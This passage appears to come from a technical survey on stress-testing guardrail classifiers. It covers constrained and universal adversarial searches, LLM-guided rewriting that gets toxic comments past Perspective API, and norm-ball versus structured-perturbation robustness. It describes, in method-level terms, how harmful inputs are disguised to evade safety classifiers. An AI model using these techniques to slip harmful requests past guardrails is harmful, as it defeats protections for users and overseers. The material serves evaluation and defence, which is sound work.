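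With a weight $\rho_j$ of 1 and a multiplier starting at 0, a record that breaks the rule by 0.2 raises the multiplier to 0.2. If the next record breaks it by 0.1, the multiplier rises to 0.3. If the third satisfies the rule with 0.05 to spare, the multiplier falls to 0.25. The program also periodically increases the weights of rules that are still broken, up to a cap. It treats a verdict that has not flipped as one more broken rule. For comparisons at a fixed budget, Nishad and colleagues shrink overlong changes before evaluating them.

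The method is used both for individual searches, which find a separate change for each record, and for a universal search, which finds a single change $\delta$ that can be added to any record, including those not used in the search. The universal change was learned from a few hundred records and tested on 3,000 others. The table gives the attack success rates for both types of search, apparently with the same L2 budget of 0.4.

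| Data | Separate change for each record | One change for all records |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 45.2% | 2.9% |
| Network traffic | 83.8% | 58.3% |
| Medical-device traffic | 97.8% | 75.4% |
| Water treatment plant | 91.2% | 49.6% |
| Water distribution plant | 25.6% | 12.2% |

A universal change that works on a record is also a valid individual change for it, so a perfect individual search would succeed at least as often. The gap in success rates is largest for loans, perhaps because a change that respects the rules for one applicant breaks them for another. But a universal change is worrying at much lower success rates, because whoever finds it can reuse it without another search or access to the model. Nishad and colleagues learned and tested the universal changes on normal records, so a success in that column is a false alarm. A guardrail tester would run the same search on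 harmful inputs to measure missed harm.

### Why text needs another kind of search

The first layer of a text classifier looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector. The tester can compute how the loss would change if that vector moved slightly, but almost no point near the vector corresponds to a token. Rounding to the nearest token usually brings back the original word. Jumping to a different word moves so far that the gradient, which describes only the immediate surroundings, may no longer predict the loss. (It can still hint at which swaps to try, and some attack programs use it that way.)

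Trying every combination is also impractical. A 20-word prompt with 50 permitted replacements for each word has about 142 million variants in which exactly three words are replaced.

One way around the problem is to search a latent space that represents text. Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, trained an encoder and a decoder on news stories, then attacked a classifier that sorts stories into four topics. They encoded each story, shifted every coordinate once by 0.05 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and decoded the result. The share of stories that the classifier then assigned to a different topic ranged from 15% for world news to 33% for science and technology.

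The decoder is the weak part. Even before any shift, it turned a story about American cyclists winning Olympic medals into a garbled report on Indian and Australian cricket. Sooksatra and colleagues accept such reconstructions because the topic is still sport. A guardrail tester could not accept them, because the decoder might turn a harmful request into a different, harmless one. Some of their successes also look like doubtful examples of classifier error. The classifier moved a story about Google's shares from business to science and technology, which a human editor might have done too.

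### Writing with the classifier in the loop

A second approach uses a language model to write the text and the classifier to steer it. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *TOXIGEN*, did this with GPT-3, then a leading model, in a method named ALICE. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing among tokens by their probability. ALICE scores each possible next token $w$ as

$$\lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w \mid \text{text so far}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}(\text{text so far} + w),$$

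where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's probability for the token and $p_{\text{CLF}}$ is the classifier's probability that the extended text belongs to the class the tester wants. To find missed harm, the tester starts the model on hateful examples and sets that class to "benign". To find false alarms, the tester starts it on harmless examples and sets the class to "toxic". ALICE keeps the ten best partial texts at each step, so an early choice does not settle the outcome.

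Hartvigsen and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 0.5, which is equivalent to ranking tokens by the product of the two probabilities. Suppose one token has a language-model probability of 0.30, and adding it would lead the classifier to assign the text a 0.10 probability of being benign. For another token, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.60. The products are 0.03 and 0.06, so ALICE ranks the second token higher even though it is less natural.

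Hartvigsen and colleagues compared ALICE with ordinary sampling from the same model on 125 prompts. ALICE's texts fooled the classifier, HateBERT, 26.4% of the time and the ordinary ones 16.8%, a difference of 12 texts that could just about be chance. Steering also made the texts milder. When the prompt was toxic, human annotators judged 67.7% of the ordinary outputs toxic but only 40.3% of ALICE's. The researchers present this as a useful way to detoxify a model's output, but a tester who needs toxic texts would have to discard more than half of what ALICE writes from toxic prompts. ALICE also writes new texts instead of altering existing ones, so there is no original label to preserve and people have to label every text.

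### Scored substitutions and free rewriting

The most common text search starts from a real input and swaps words or characters. A typical program first ranks the words by how much removing each one lowers the harm score. It then tries the permitted replacements for the top-ranked word, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and moves to the next word until the verdict flips or the budget runs out. For the 20-word prompt above, ranking the words and replacing three of them takes about 170 queries instead of 142 million.

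This greedy search uses fewer queries, but it can miss two swaps that work only together. A beam search keeps several partly changed texts at each stage, and a genetic algorithm combines parts of the more successful texts. Both need more queries than the greedy search. All of these searches need the classifier's score, which some commercial services do not return.

More recent work lets a language model rewrite the whole text. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) compared several methods of getting toxic comments past Google's toxicity detector, Perspective API. Replacing words with dictionary synonyms got 6% to 20% of the comments through, depending on the kind of toxicity. Polyjuice, which rewrites sentences with the small language model GPT-2, got 35% to 49% through. In one of the five tests, they also prompted a much larger model,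 PaLM 2, to explain why a comment was toxic and then disguise the toxicity, and 57% of the results got through.

These rates assume that the rewritten comments are still toxic, which is generous for Polyjuice because its edits include negating sentences and deleting parts of them, and either can remove an insult. The gap between synonym substitution and rewriting is probably real, but some of it may come from rewritten comments that are no longer toxic.

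Lal and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find kinds of harm missing from their starting examples. They left out one kind, such as threats, gave each method 25 comments of other kinds, and counted the outputs that both fooled the detector and belonged to the missing kind. No method got above 6%. PaLM 2 classified the outputs by kind of harm with only 76% to 86% accuracy, so rates this low are unreliable. A search mostly finds variations on its starting examples, so running it longer is a poor substitute for starting from a wider range of harmful inputs.

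### When a search finds nothing

A failed search shows that this method, with this much effort, found no input that flips the verdict. More effort can change the result substantially. Nishad and colleagues compared their individual search with MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that also respects the rules. On loan applications, with 300 rounds each, their search succeeded on 45.2% of records and MoEvA2 on 19.4%. With 625 rounds and ten times as many candidates per round for MoEvA2, their search succeeded on 56.6% and MoEvA2 on 69.4%, although each MoEvA2 round now took about six times as long as a round of their search.

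*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that an attack's settings can change its success rate by an order of magnitude. It recommends trying random starting points at least once to see whether the result changes, and reports that ten or more work well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports a gain of 10% or more from attacking each input several times from random starting points.

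But extra effort helps little if the method does not suit the allowed set. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They compared a 200-step gradient search over the angle and shifts with two methods that need only the classifier's outputs. One tries ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst, and the other tries all 775 points on a grid. The table gives the share of test images that standard classifiers still got right.

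| Search | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both sets of photographs, 200 gradient steps did about as well as one random transformation. A tester who ran only the gradient search on CIFAR-10 would have reported 63% accuracy under the worst allowed change, when the true figure is below 3%.

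Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks, with large flat areas for the digits. A gradient search gets stuck on the nearest peak or never leaves the flat area. The same kind of search works well in pixel space because it has many directions to move in and the peaks it reaches tend to be about equally high. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that a grid finds the most failures for rotations and shifts. But grids quickly become impractical as dimensions are added, since ten values for each of ten latent coordinates already make ten billion points.

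Newer models still have this problem. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images, and counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. Gradient search did no better than random sampling when they varied only the camera's roll, and did worse when they also varied the contrast.

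A global optimiser, GeoRobust, found the most failures at every roll limit. It divides the range of angles and contrasts into boxes, tests a point in each, and keeps splitting the boxes that might still contain the worst case. After ten rounds, the boxes still being considered covered less than 20% of the range. The rest has not been shown to be safe, although Theau and Ducoffe describe it that way. The optimiser has only set the other boxes aside for now, and it is guaranteed to reach the worst case only if the error varies smoothly and the number of rounds is unlimited.

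Every search needs random sampling from the same allowed set as a baseline. If a search finds no more failures than random draws do, its score or its steps are not helping, and its failure to find anything is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. For norm-ball tests, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats a gradient search as probably broken if 100,000 random points include a failure that the search missed. The paper also checks that the attack's success rate reaches 100% when the budget is unlimited, but this check does not carry over to most structured families, because a classifier may get an image right at every angle of rotation.

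A fair comparison requires random draws that come from the same allowed set, pass the same label check and use at least as many queries as the search. Otherwise the search may look better only because it had looser limits or more tries. The random baseline also shows how common the failures are. If a search finds a failure for 80% of harmful inputs and ten random draws find one for 75%, ordinary users will run into the problem without trying. If the random draws find one for only 2%, finding a failure takes a deliberate search.

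Random draws also let the tester put a statistical upper limit on how often the verdict flips, which a failed search does not. If 300 independent draws from one input's allowed set all keep the correct verdict, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such draws would flip it. In a set of 142 million rewordings, each equally likely to be drawn, more than a million could still flip the verdict.

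## Why a norm ball can miss structured changes

Much of the research on robust image classifiers measures robustness inside a norm ball. A good result there covers a structured change only if the changed image lies inside the ball, and many changes that preserve an image's meaning move the image far outside it. A classifier can also become much more robust inside the ball without becoming any more robust to structured changes.

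### When the ball covers the allowed set

A harmful input $x$ is safe from disguise within a set if even the lowest score in that set stays above the operating threshold $\tau$. Write $B_\epsilon(x)$ for the norm ball around $x$. If the ball contains the allowed set $A_b(x)$, then

$$\min_{x' \in A_b(x)} f(x') \;\ge\; \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} f(x'),$$

because a search over fewer points cannot find a lower minimum. So a classifier that flags every point in the ball also flags every permitted variant. If some variants lie outside the ball, nothing follows about those variants.

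A norm ball can contain every change a tester allows when the change is brightening an image. Adding the same amount to every colour value, up to 8 of the 256 levels, stays inside the usual L-infinity ball of 8/255. If the tester allows 20 levels, the ball covers only the first 8, and the classifier may fail at the ninth.

Shifting the image by one pixel, by contrast, turns some black pixels white where a black area meets a white one. This changes them by 255 levels, about 32 times the budget. Engstrom and colleagues point out that images close in norm look alike, but the converse need not hold. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) checked this on the whole CIFAR-10 test set in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*. They scaled, rotated and shifted each image and measured the size of the change in three norms. None of the changed images fell within the usual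 budgets.

Making the ball bigger does not solve the problem. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity ball large enough to include the one-pixel shift would need a budget of nearly 1. With a budget of only 0.5, the ball around any image already contains the uniform mid-grey image. The balls around a harmful image and a benign one therefore overlap, and no classifier can label everything in the first ball harmful and everything in the second benign.

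These small shifts cause errors even in large modern models. *Lost in Translation* (2024) moves the crop of a photograph by one pixel, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. The most accurate model it tested was DINOv2, a large image model from Meta. DINOv2's output stayed the same less than 85% of the time when the one-pixel shift was random, and for less than 63% of images when an adversary chose the shift.

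The norm ball is not contained in the allowed set either. An attack that succeeds inside the ball does not show that the classifier fails on the allowed set, because the attack may have used a noise pattern that no rotation or shift could produce. Robustness inside the ball can also conflict with robustness to structured changes. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a toy dataset in which one feature is much more reliable than the rest. A classifier that relies on that feature withstands small noise but fails when a shift moves the feature.

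### A linear example

A classifier with a linear score shows how the two kinds of robustness can come apart. Suppose a harmful image's raw score, before the sigmoid, is 1 above the threshold. Split the weight vector into a part along the data manifold, of length 0.5, and a part across it, of length 10. A step of length $r$ lowers the score by at most $r$ times the weight in that direction, so the shortest steps that flip the verdict are

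$$d_{\text{across}} = \frac{1}{10} = 0.1, \qquad d_{\text{along}} = \frac{1}{0.5} = 2.0.$$

An attacker who may move in any direction combines the two parts and needs a step of $1/\sqrt{10^2 + 0.5^2}$, which is also 0.100 to three decimal places. The result of a norm-bounded test therefore depends almost entirely on the weight across the manifold.

Suppose the developer then trains the classifier until its weight across the manifold is zero. The smallest change in any direction that flips the classifier's output grows from 0.1 to 2.0, a twentyfold improvement. But the smallest such change along the manifold is still 2.0, so a change of size 3 along the manifold still defeats the classifier.

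If the developer instead halves the weight along the manifold, the on-manifold change needed to flip the verdict doubles from 2.0 to 4.0. The norm-bounded distance grows by less than 0.1%, so a tester who measured only that distance would probably conclude that the training had no effect.

Real classifiers are not linear and real manifolds curve, so the two weights vary from one input to the next. But there is reason to expect the weight across the manifold to be larger, because training examples vary along the manifold and hardly at all across it. Ordinary training therefore does little to correct the classifier's behaviour in directions that lead off the manifold.

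Stutz and colleagues give a more formal version of this argument. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss at $x$, and suppose that good training has made $g$ constant on the manifold near $x$. For any nearby point $x'$ on the manifold, $g(x') - g(x) = 0$. By the mean value theorem, the gradient of $g$ somewhere between the two points is then perpendicular to the line joining them. As $x'$ approaches $x$, this becomes

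$$\langle \nabla g(x),\, v \rangle = 0 \quad \text{for every direction } v \text{ along the manifold at } x.$$

If the loss is constant along the manifold, any nonzero gradient is perpendicular to the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold immediately. This assumption can only hold approximately, because if the loss were exactly constant along the manifold within the perturbation budget, there would be no on-manifold failures to find.

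### Testing the idea on images

Stutz and colleagues tested this on four image datasets. The manifold of FONTS, the synthetic letters described earlier, is known exactly because the program that draws the letters defines every valid image. The other three datasets were handwritten characters from EMNIST, clothes from Fashion-MNIST, and faces from CelebA, which the classifiers sorted into male and female. For these three, the researchers approximated the manifold of each class with a VAE-GAN, an encoder and decoder trained against a third network trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones.

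They trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount of data, so that the networks ranged from poor to good at the basic task. They then attacked every network in two ways. The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far more than 8/255 but leaves black-and-white characters readable. The on-manifold attack was their latent search, with the same budget as before.

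The ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost at right angles. On FONTS, the valid letter nearest to each example was almost always the original image, so the perturbations had hardly moved the images along the manifold. A rougher measurement on EMNIST, which approximated the manifold with flat patches, gave the same result.

This is weaker evidence about classifiers than it may seem, because random noise would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle, whatever the classifier. With the letter and font fixed, a FONTS image has 784 pixel values but can vary in only six ways, so a completely random change would on average have less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. For the EMNIST patch, which has at most 50 directions out of 784, the figure is about 6%. The plain black background makes it even easier to leave the manifold, since any speck in the background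 takes the image off it. For a tester, however, the cause matters less than the result, which is that an ordinary attack uses almost none of its perturbation budget on realistic changes.

As the networks were trained on more images, their test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell. The success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed, except in networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples, where it depended on test error. Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern with a different norm, a different attack and several other network designs.

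They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to get new examples right. An on-manifold failure is a realistic image that could have appeared in the test set, and the search finds it sooner. In the linear example, more data would reduce the weight along the manifold without changing the weight across it. Two networks can therefore have the same norm-bounded robustness but very different on-manifold robustness, and ordinary test error may be a better indicator of on-manifold robustness than norm-bounded robustness is.

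If they are right, training on on-manifold failures should also improve accuracy on ordinary images. It did on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder imitated real images less well. Training on the worst rotations, shifts and similar transformations restored the benefit on both datasets. Training on ordinary adversarial examples made the task harder, and on FONTS a network needed roughly one and a half to two times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

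It is uncertain how far these results extend to image guardrails. The images are tiny compared with those a guardrail such as NVIDIA's processes, and only FONTS has a known manifold. On Fashion-MNIST, the link between test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks was weaker, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the decoder producing images unlike the network's real mistakes. On CelebA, the success rate still fell as accuracy improved, but most of the on-manifold examples did not look very realistic, so it is a rather doubtful measure of on-manifold robustness.

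### Mistakes on the manifold itself

Before this work, a common explanation of adversarial examples was that they all lie off the manifold, and researchers had built defences on that assumption. If it were true, a structured test that stayed on the manifold would find nothing. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed with an artificial dataset that it need not be. (Most people know the paper by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*.)

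The dataset consists of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point lies on. A point's distance from the centre shows whether it is on the manifold and which label it has, so there is no need to approximate the manifold or worry about whether a perturbation preserves the label.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. They then searched for errors along the spheres by repeatedly taking a gradient step and rescaling the point to its original length, which put it back on its sphere. This search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two nearest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

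A classifier can ignore part of its input and still classify almost all random points correctly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that measures the length of only some of the coordinates. If it reads 250 of them, the squared length it measures is usually about 0.5 for a point on the inner sphere and 0.845 for a point on the outer one. With a cut-off at 0.63, it misclassifies fewer than one random point in 10,000.

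But an attacker can take a typical outer point, shrink the coordinates the classifier uses until their squared length is just under 0.63, and stretch the others until theirs is just over 1.06. The total is still 1.69, so the point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now puts it on the inner one. The point has moved by about 0.17, while the spheres are 0.3 apart. Random points almost never have their squared length divided so unevenly, so a random test set is very unlikely to reveal the fault. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that with 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62% of its input and still be wrong only about once in $10^{14}$ points.

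They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier on this dataset. If it gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, with $p$ at least one half, then the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error satisfies

$$d \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. The reason is geometric. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even if all the errors are packed around one pole, the patch they form reaches almost to the equator and therefore close to most points.

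With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.10. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000, to one in ten million, raises the limit only to about 0.23, so a developer who wants failures to be twice as far away has to make them far rarer.

The limit gets weaker as the number of dimensions falls. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors. The spheres are also an unusual manifold, because in a 500-dimensional space only one direction, towards or away from the centre, leads off them. Realistic photographs, by contrast, have far fewer ways to vary than they have pixels. The spheres show that an extremely accurate classifier can have on-manifold errors close to almost every input, but not how common such errors are in photographs.

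The errors are also avoidable. A network with a simpler design that happens to suit spheres learned to separate them perfectly from the same 50 million points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates them almost perfectly with a modest amount of data, even under attack. The method links any two points that are closer than a chosen distance. Points on the inner sphere are nearly all about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so a suitable distance links the inner points to each other and leaves the outer ones isolated. Both solutions exploit the dataset's regularity, but a harmful-image classifier has no comparable regularity to exploit.

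Gilmer and colleagues were cautious about extending their sphere result to real images. For the MNIST digits, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of real digits therefore allows much greater robustness without a reduction in test error, which the geometry of the spheres does not.

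The two papers disagree less than their main claims suggest. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but they also found failures on the manifold when they searched for them. In both studies, the way to reduce on-manifold failures is to make fewer mistakes on realistic inputs.

### How much noise a classifier accepts

A more recent explanation of ordinary adversarial examples looks at everything that a classifier would confidently put in a class, including images that no camera would produce. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint from March, call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. For a class $c$ it consists of all images $x$ with

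$$p(c \mid x) > 0.9.$$

To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is 90% sure that it sees, say, a cat. They repeat this many times and measure how widely the resulting images spread, using the participation ratio,

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images in the $j$-th principal direction. If the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly $k$. The table compares the ratio for real photographs of a class with the ratio for the images that each model accepts. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, has no fixed classes, so for CLIP the accepted images are those that match a caption strongly enough.

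| Model and images | Values per image | Real photographs | Images the model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| CLIP, small images, "cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

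Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the images a network confidently assigns to a class spread over nearly every direction, they come close to every point in the space, so any photograph of a dog has images nearby that the network confidently classifies as a cat. If so, networks should be harder to attack when this set of images is narrower. They compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robust accuracy, which is the share of test images a network classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks with perturbations limited to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, and a noise image had to move farther before they confidently assigned it to the class. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

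This is a correlation. Salvatore and colleagues did not train a network to accept a narrower set and test whether it became more robust, and training on adversarial examples could produce both the narrower set and the robustness. In their simplified model, the accepted set is an ellipsoid that gets closer to a random point as it gains dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50, which is a distance of about 7. A change within the 8/255 budget can be at most 1.7 long, so the model predicts the direction of the effect but doesn't explain why such small attacks work.

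The participation ratio measures how evenly the sampled images spread out, which differs from dimension in the strict sense. If a network's output varies continuously, any image it accepts with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small region that it also accepts, so the accepted set has all 3,072 dimensions whether the network is robust or fragile. For a fragile network, the sampled images are slightly altered random noise, which already varies in every direction. The high ratio is still informative because it means that a small change can make the network accept almost any noise as a cat, but it does not estimate the accepted set's volume.

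For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues required a match of 0.6 between image and caption. Real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a vague caption, so the measured set leaves out most real photographs. The ratio was about the same when they replaced the caption with meaningless letters.

Almost all the sampled images look like noise to a person. A few from the most robust networks are recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and these come from the classes with the lowest ratios. The measurements therefore mostly concern how classifiers behave off the manifold. They help explain why an ordinary attack finds failures so easily, and why even the best networks could still improve against it. They do not measure how a classifier handles a rotated photograph, so a guardrail for images could stop accepting noise altogether and still misjudge a harmful picture that someone has rotated or cropped.

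### What carries over to text

The inclusion argument is purely logical, so it holds for any input. For text, a tester can draw the ball around a prompt's embedding. Robustness inside that ball covers a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's embedding also falls inside it. The tester can check this by computing the paraphrase's embedding and measuring its distance from the prompt's.

The linear example also applies directly to text classifiers that use a linear probe, which computes $w^\top h + b$ from an embedding $h$. A step in a given direction flips the probe's classification at a distance equal to the margin divided by the weight in that direction. This calculation is exact for the probe, but most points near $h$ are not the embedding of any prompt. Finding the directions in which rewording a prompt can move $h$ requires measurement.

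The findings of Stutz and colleagues suggest that a guardrail trained on more varied harmful prompts would withstand more rewordings, while its robustness inside a ball of embeddings might not change. This is plausible, but their experiments used only images, and their on-manifold search needs a decoder that stays within one class, which text lacks.

The spheres are an even looser analogy. A classifier for harmful prompts may well rely on some signs of harm and ignore others. Rewording a prompt could then shift the harm into the signs it ignores, much as the attack on the spheres shifts length into coordinates that the sphere classifier ignores. But the limit derived by Gilmer and colleagues assumes that points are spread evenly over a smooth sphere. Prompts are discrete sequences of tokens, and some are far more common than others, so the formula gives no distance for them.

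Salvatore and colleagues mention language only as a subject for future work. They think a language model would probably continue exponentially many gibberish sequences with any given next token, and do so confidently, but they did not test this. A guardrail is usually correct to accept gibberish as benign. It fails when the text still works as a harmful request to the chatbot behind it, and counting the gibberish that a classifier accepts would not show how often that happens.

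## Does robustness to one perturbation family carry over to another

Adversarial training can make a classifier more robust. A search alters training examples to fool the classifier, which then learns from the altered versions. The developer has to choose which alterations to train on, and users and attackers may well make others, so several teams have trained classifiers on one perturbation family and tested them on another. The results range from complete protection to none, and in some cases the training made the classifier worse at handling other perturbations.

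### From one kind of image change to another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared five types of image change. (This is a different Kang from the lead author of *POLY-GUARD*.) Three are norm balls in pixel space: L-infinity, L2 and L1, which limits the total size of the pixel changes. The fourth is also a norm ball, but it limits the largest change to the frequency coefficients that JPEG stores instead of pixels. The fifth, elastic deformation, moves each pixel a short distance and smooths the movements so that neighbouring pixels move together. It is the only one of the five that changes where things are in the picture.

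The researchers used ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They tested each perturbation type at six or seven sizes, each double the one before. L-infinity changes ranged from 1 to 32 of the 256 colour levels, and elastic deformations from 0.25 to 16 pixels, measured before smoothing. They ran the resulting 32 attacks against networks trained on each type at a range of sizes.

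Robustness to elastic deformation carried over poorly to other attacks. Networks trained on elastic deformation did better against it than against any other type of attack. Training on deformations of at least 4 pixels generally raised accuracy against deformations that large, but it lowered accuracy against all the other attacks. Compared with L-infinity training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against all others, including elastic deformation.

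The elastic results may somewhat overstate robustness, because Kang and colleagues were not confident that their search found the worst deformations, even though they gave it twice as many steps as the other searches.

### Why one budget per type can reverse the conclusion

If a study tests each perturbation type at a single size, its conclusion about transfer can depend almost entirely on the sizes chosen. If the elastic attack is much stronger than the L-infinity attack, a network trained on L-infinity changes will seem no more robust to elastic ones, even if it would withstand weaker deformations. Kang and colleagues showed this with their own data by deliberately picking mismatched ranges of sizes, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did over the full ranges.

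They suggest choosing a range of sizes for each perturbation type, based on how it affects networks trained against it. At the smallest size, a trained network should be almost as accurate as an ordinary network is on unaltered images. At the largest, the attack should substantially reduce accuracy even in networks trained against it, or alter the images enough to confuse people.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same team, gives a clear example. A network trained on large L2 changes appeared to defend well against small elastic deformations, but the protection disappeared against large ones. Two testers using different deformation sizes could therefore disagree about whether robustness transfers from L2 to elastic deformation, even though both had measured correctly.

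Testing at a single perturbation size can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose guardrail A still flags 90% of harmful images after the worst deformation of up to 1 pixel, but only 30% after the worst of up to 8 pixels, while guardrail B flags 80% and 60%. A tester who stops at 1 pixel will choose A, although B is far better against the larger deformations, so it is best to plot results over a range of size limits.

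### Attacks that the developer did not foresee

In the follow-up, Kang and colleagues reserved six attacks for testing: L1, JPEG, elastic deformation, and three that add fog, snow or a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The weather is adversarial too, because a search decides, for example, where the fog is thickest. They scored a network $M$ against an attack $A$ over six sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}.$$

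The numerator is the sum of the network's accuracies under the attack at each size. The denominator is the sum of the best accuracies the researchers could get by training on that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well, on average, as networks trained on the attack. The division also makes scores for strong and weak attacks easier to compare.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L-infinity | Mean score against the six reserved attacks |
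|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, up to 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, up to 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, up to 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, up to 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| L-infinity (8) and L2 (2,400) together | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

The network trained on changes of up to 4 levels does better against the reserved attacks and makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images than the one trained on changes of up to 16 levels, but a developer who looked only at the L-infinity score would choose the 16-level network. Lower accuracy on unaltered images does not fully explain the decline in scores against the reserved attacks, since the network with the largest L2 budget is the least accurate on unaltered images and still scores 50.5 against those attacks.

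The table also shows that the benefits of norm-bounded training partly carry over to other attacks. L2 training raised the mean score from 14.0 to 50.7, and scores rose substantially for every reserved attack except fog. Elastic deformation, snow and Gabor noise look nothing like L2 noise, so part of what the network learned was general. The mean slightly overstates transfer to structured changes, because two of the six attacks, L1 and JPEG, are also norm-bounded. A large gap remains, since networks trained for a particular attack scored above 80 against it.

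Training on two perturbation types at once helped little. Adding L-infinity perturbations to L2 training doubled the computation but barely changed the mean score. Networks trained on both L-infinity and elastic perturbations never matched one trained on moderate elastic deformation alone.

Other training methods can achieve some of the gain without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a ResNet-50's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Training a larger network on about a billion extra images raised the mean score from 13.4 to 19.0, a small gain for so much data. Stutz and colleagues found that more data makes on-manifold failures rarer, but adversarial fog and stripes may well take an image off the manifold, where more photographs would not be expected to help much.

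*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a newer and much larger experiment. The researchers adapted 40 pretrained image networks to six small datasets using different training methods, which produced 1,440 classifiers, all trained on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. They then tested the classifiers on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks and on random corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Robustness to the types of change not used in training depended heavily on the starting network. Convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, often did best if they had been pretrained on a large labelled dataset, although most recent interest has been in attention-based designs.

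Two guardrail classifiers with the same adversarial training may therefore differ considerably in how well the resulting robustness carries over to other perturbation families. But the study tests each norm at only one budget, a weakness Kang and colleagues warned about. It also draws its structured changes at random instead of searching for the worst case.

### Defences that held up across several norms

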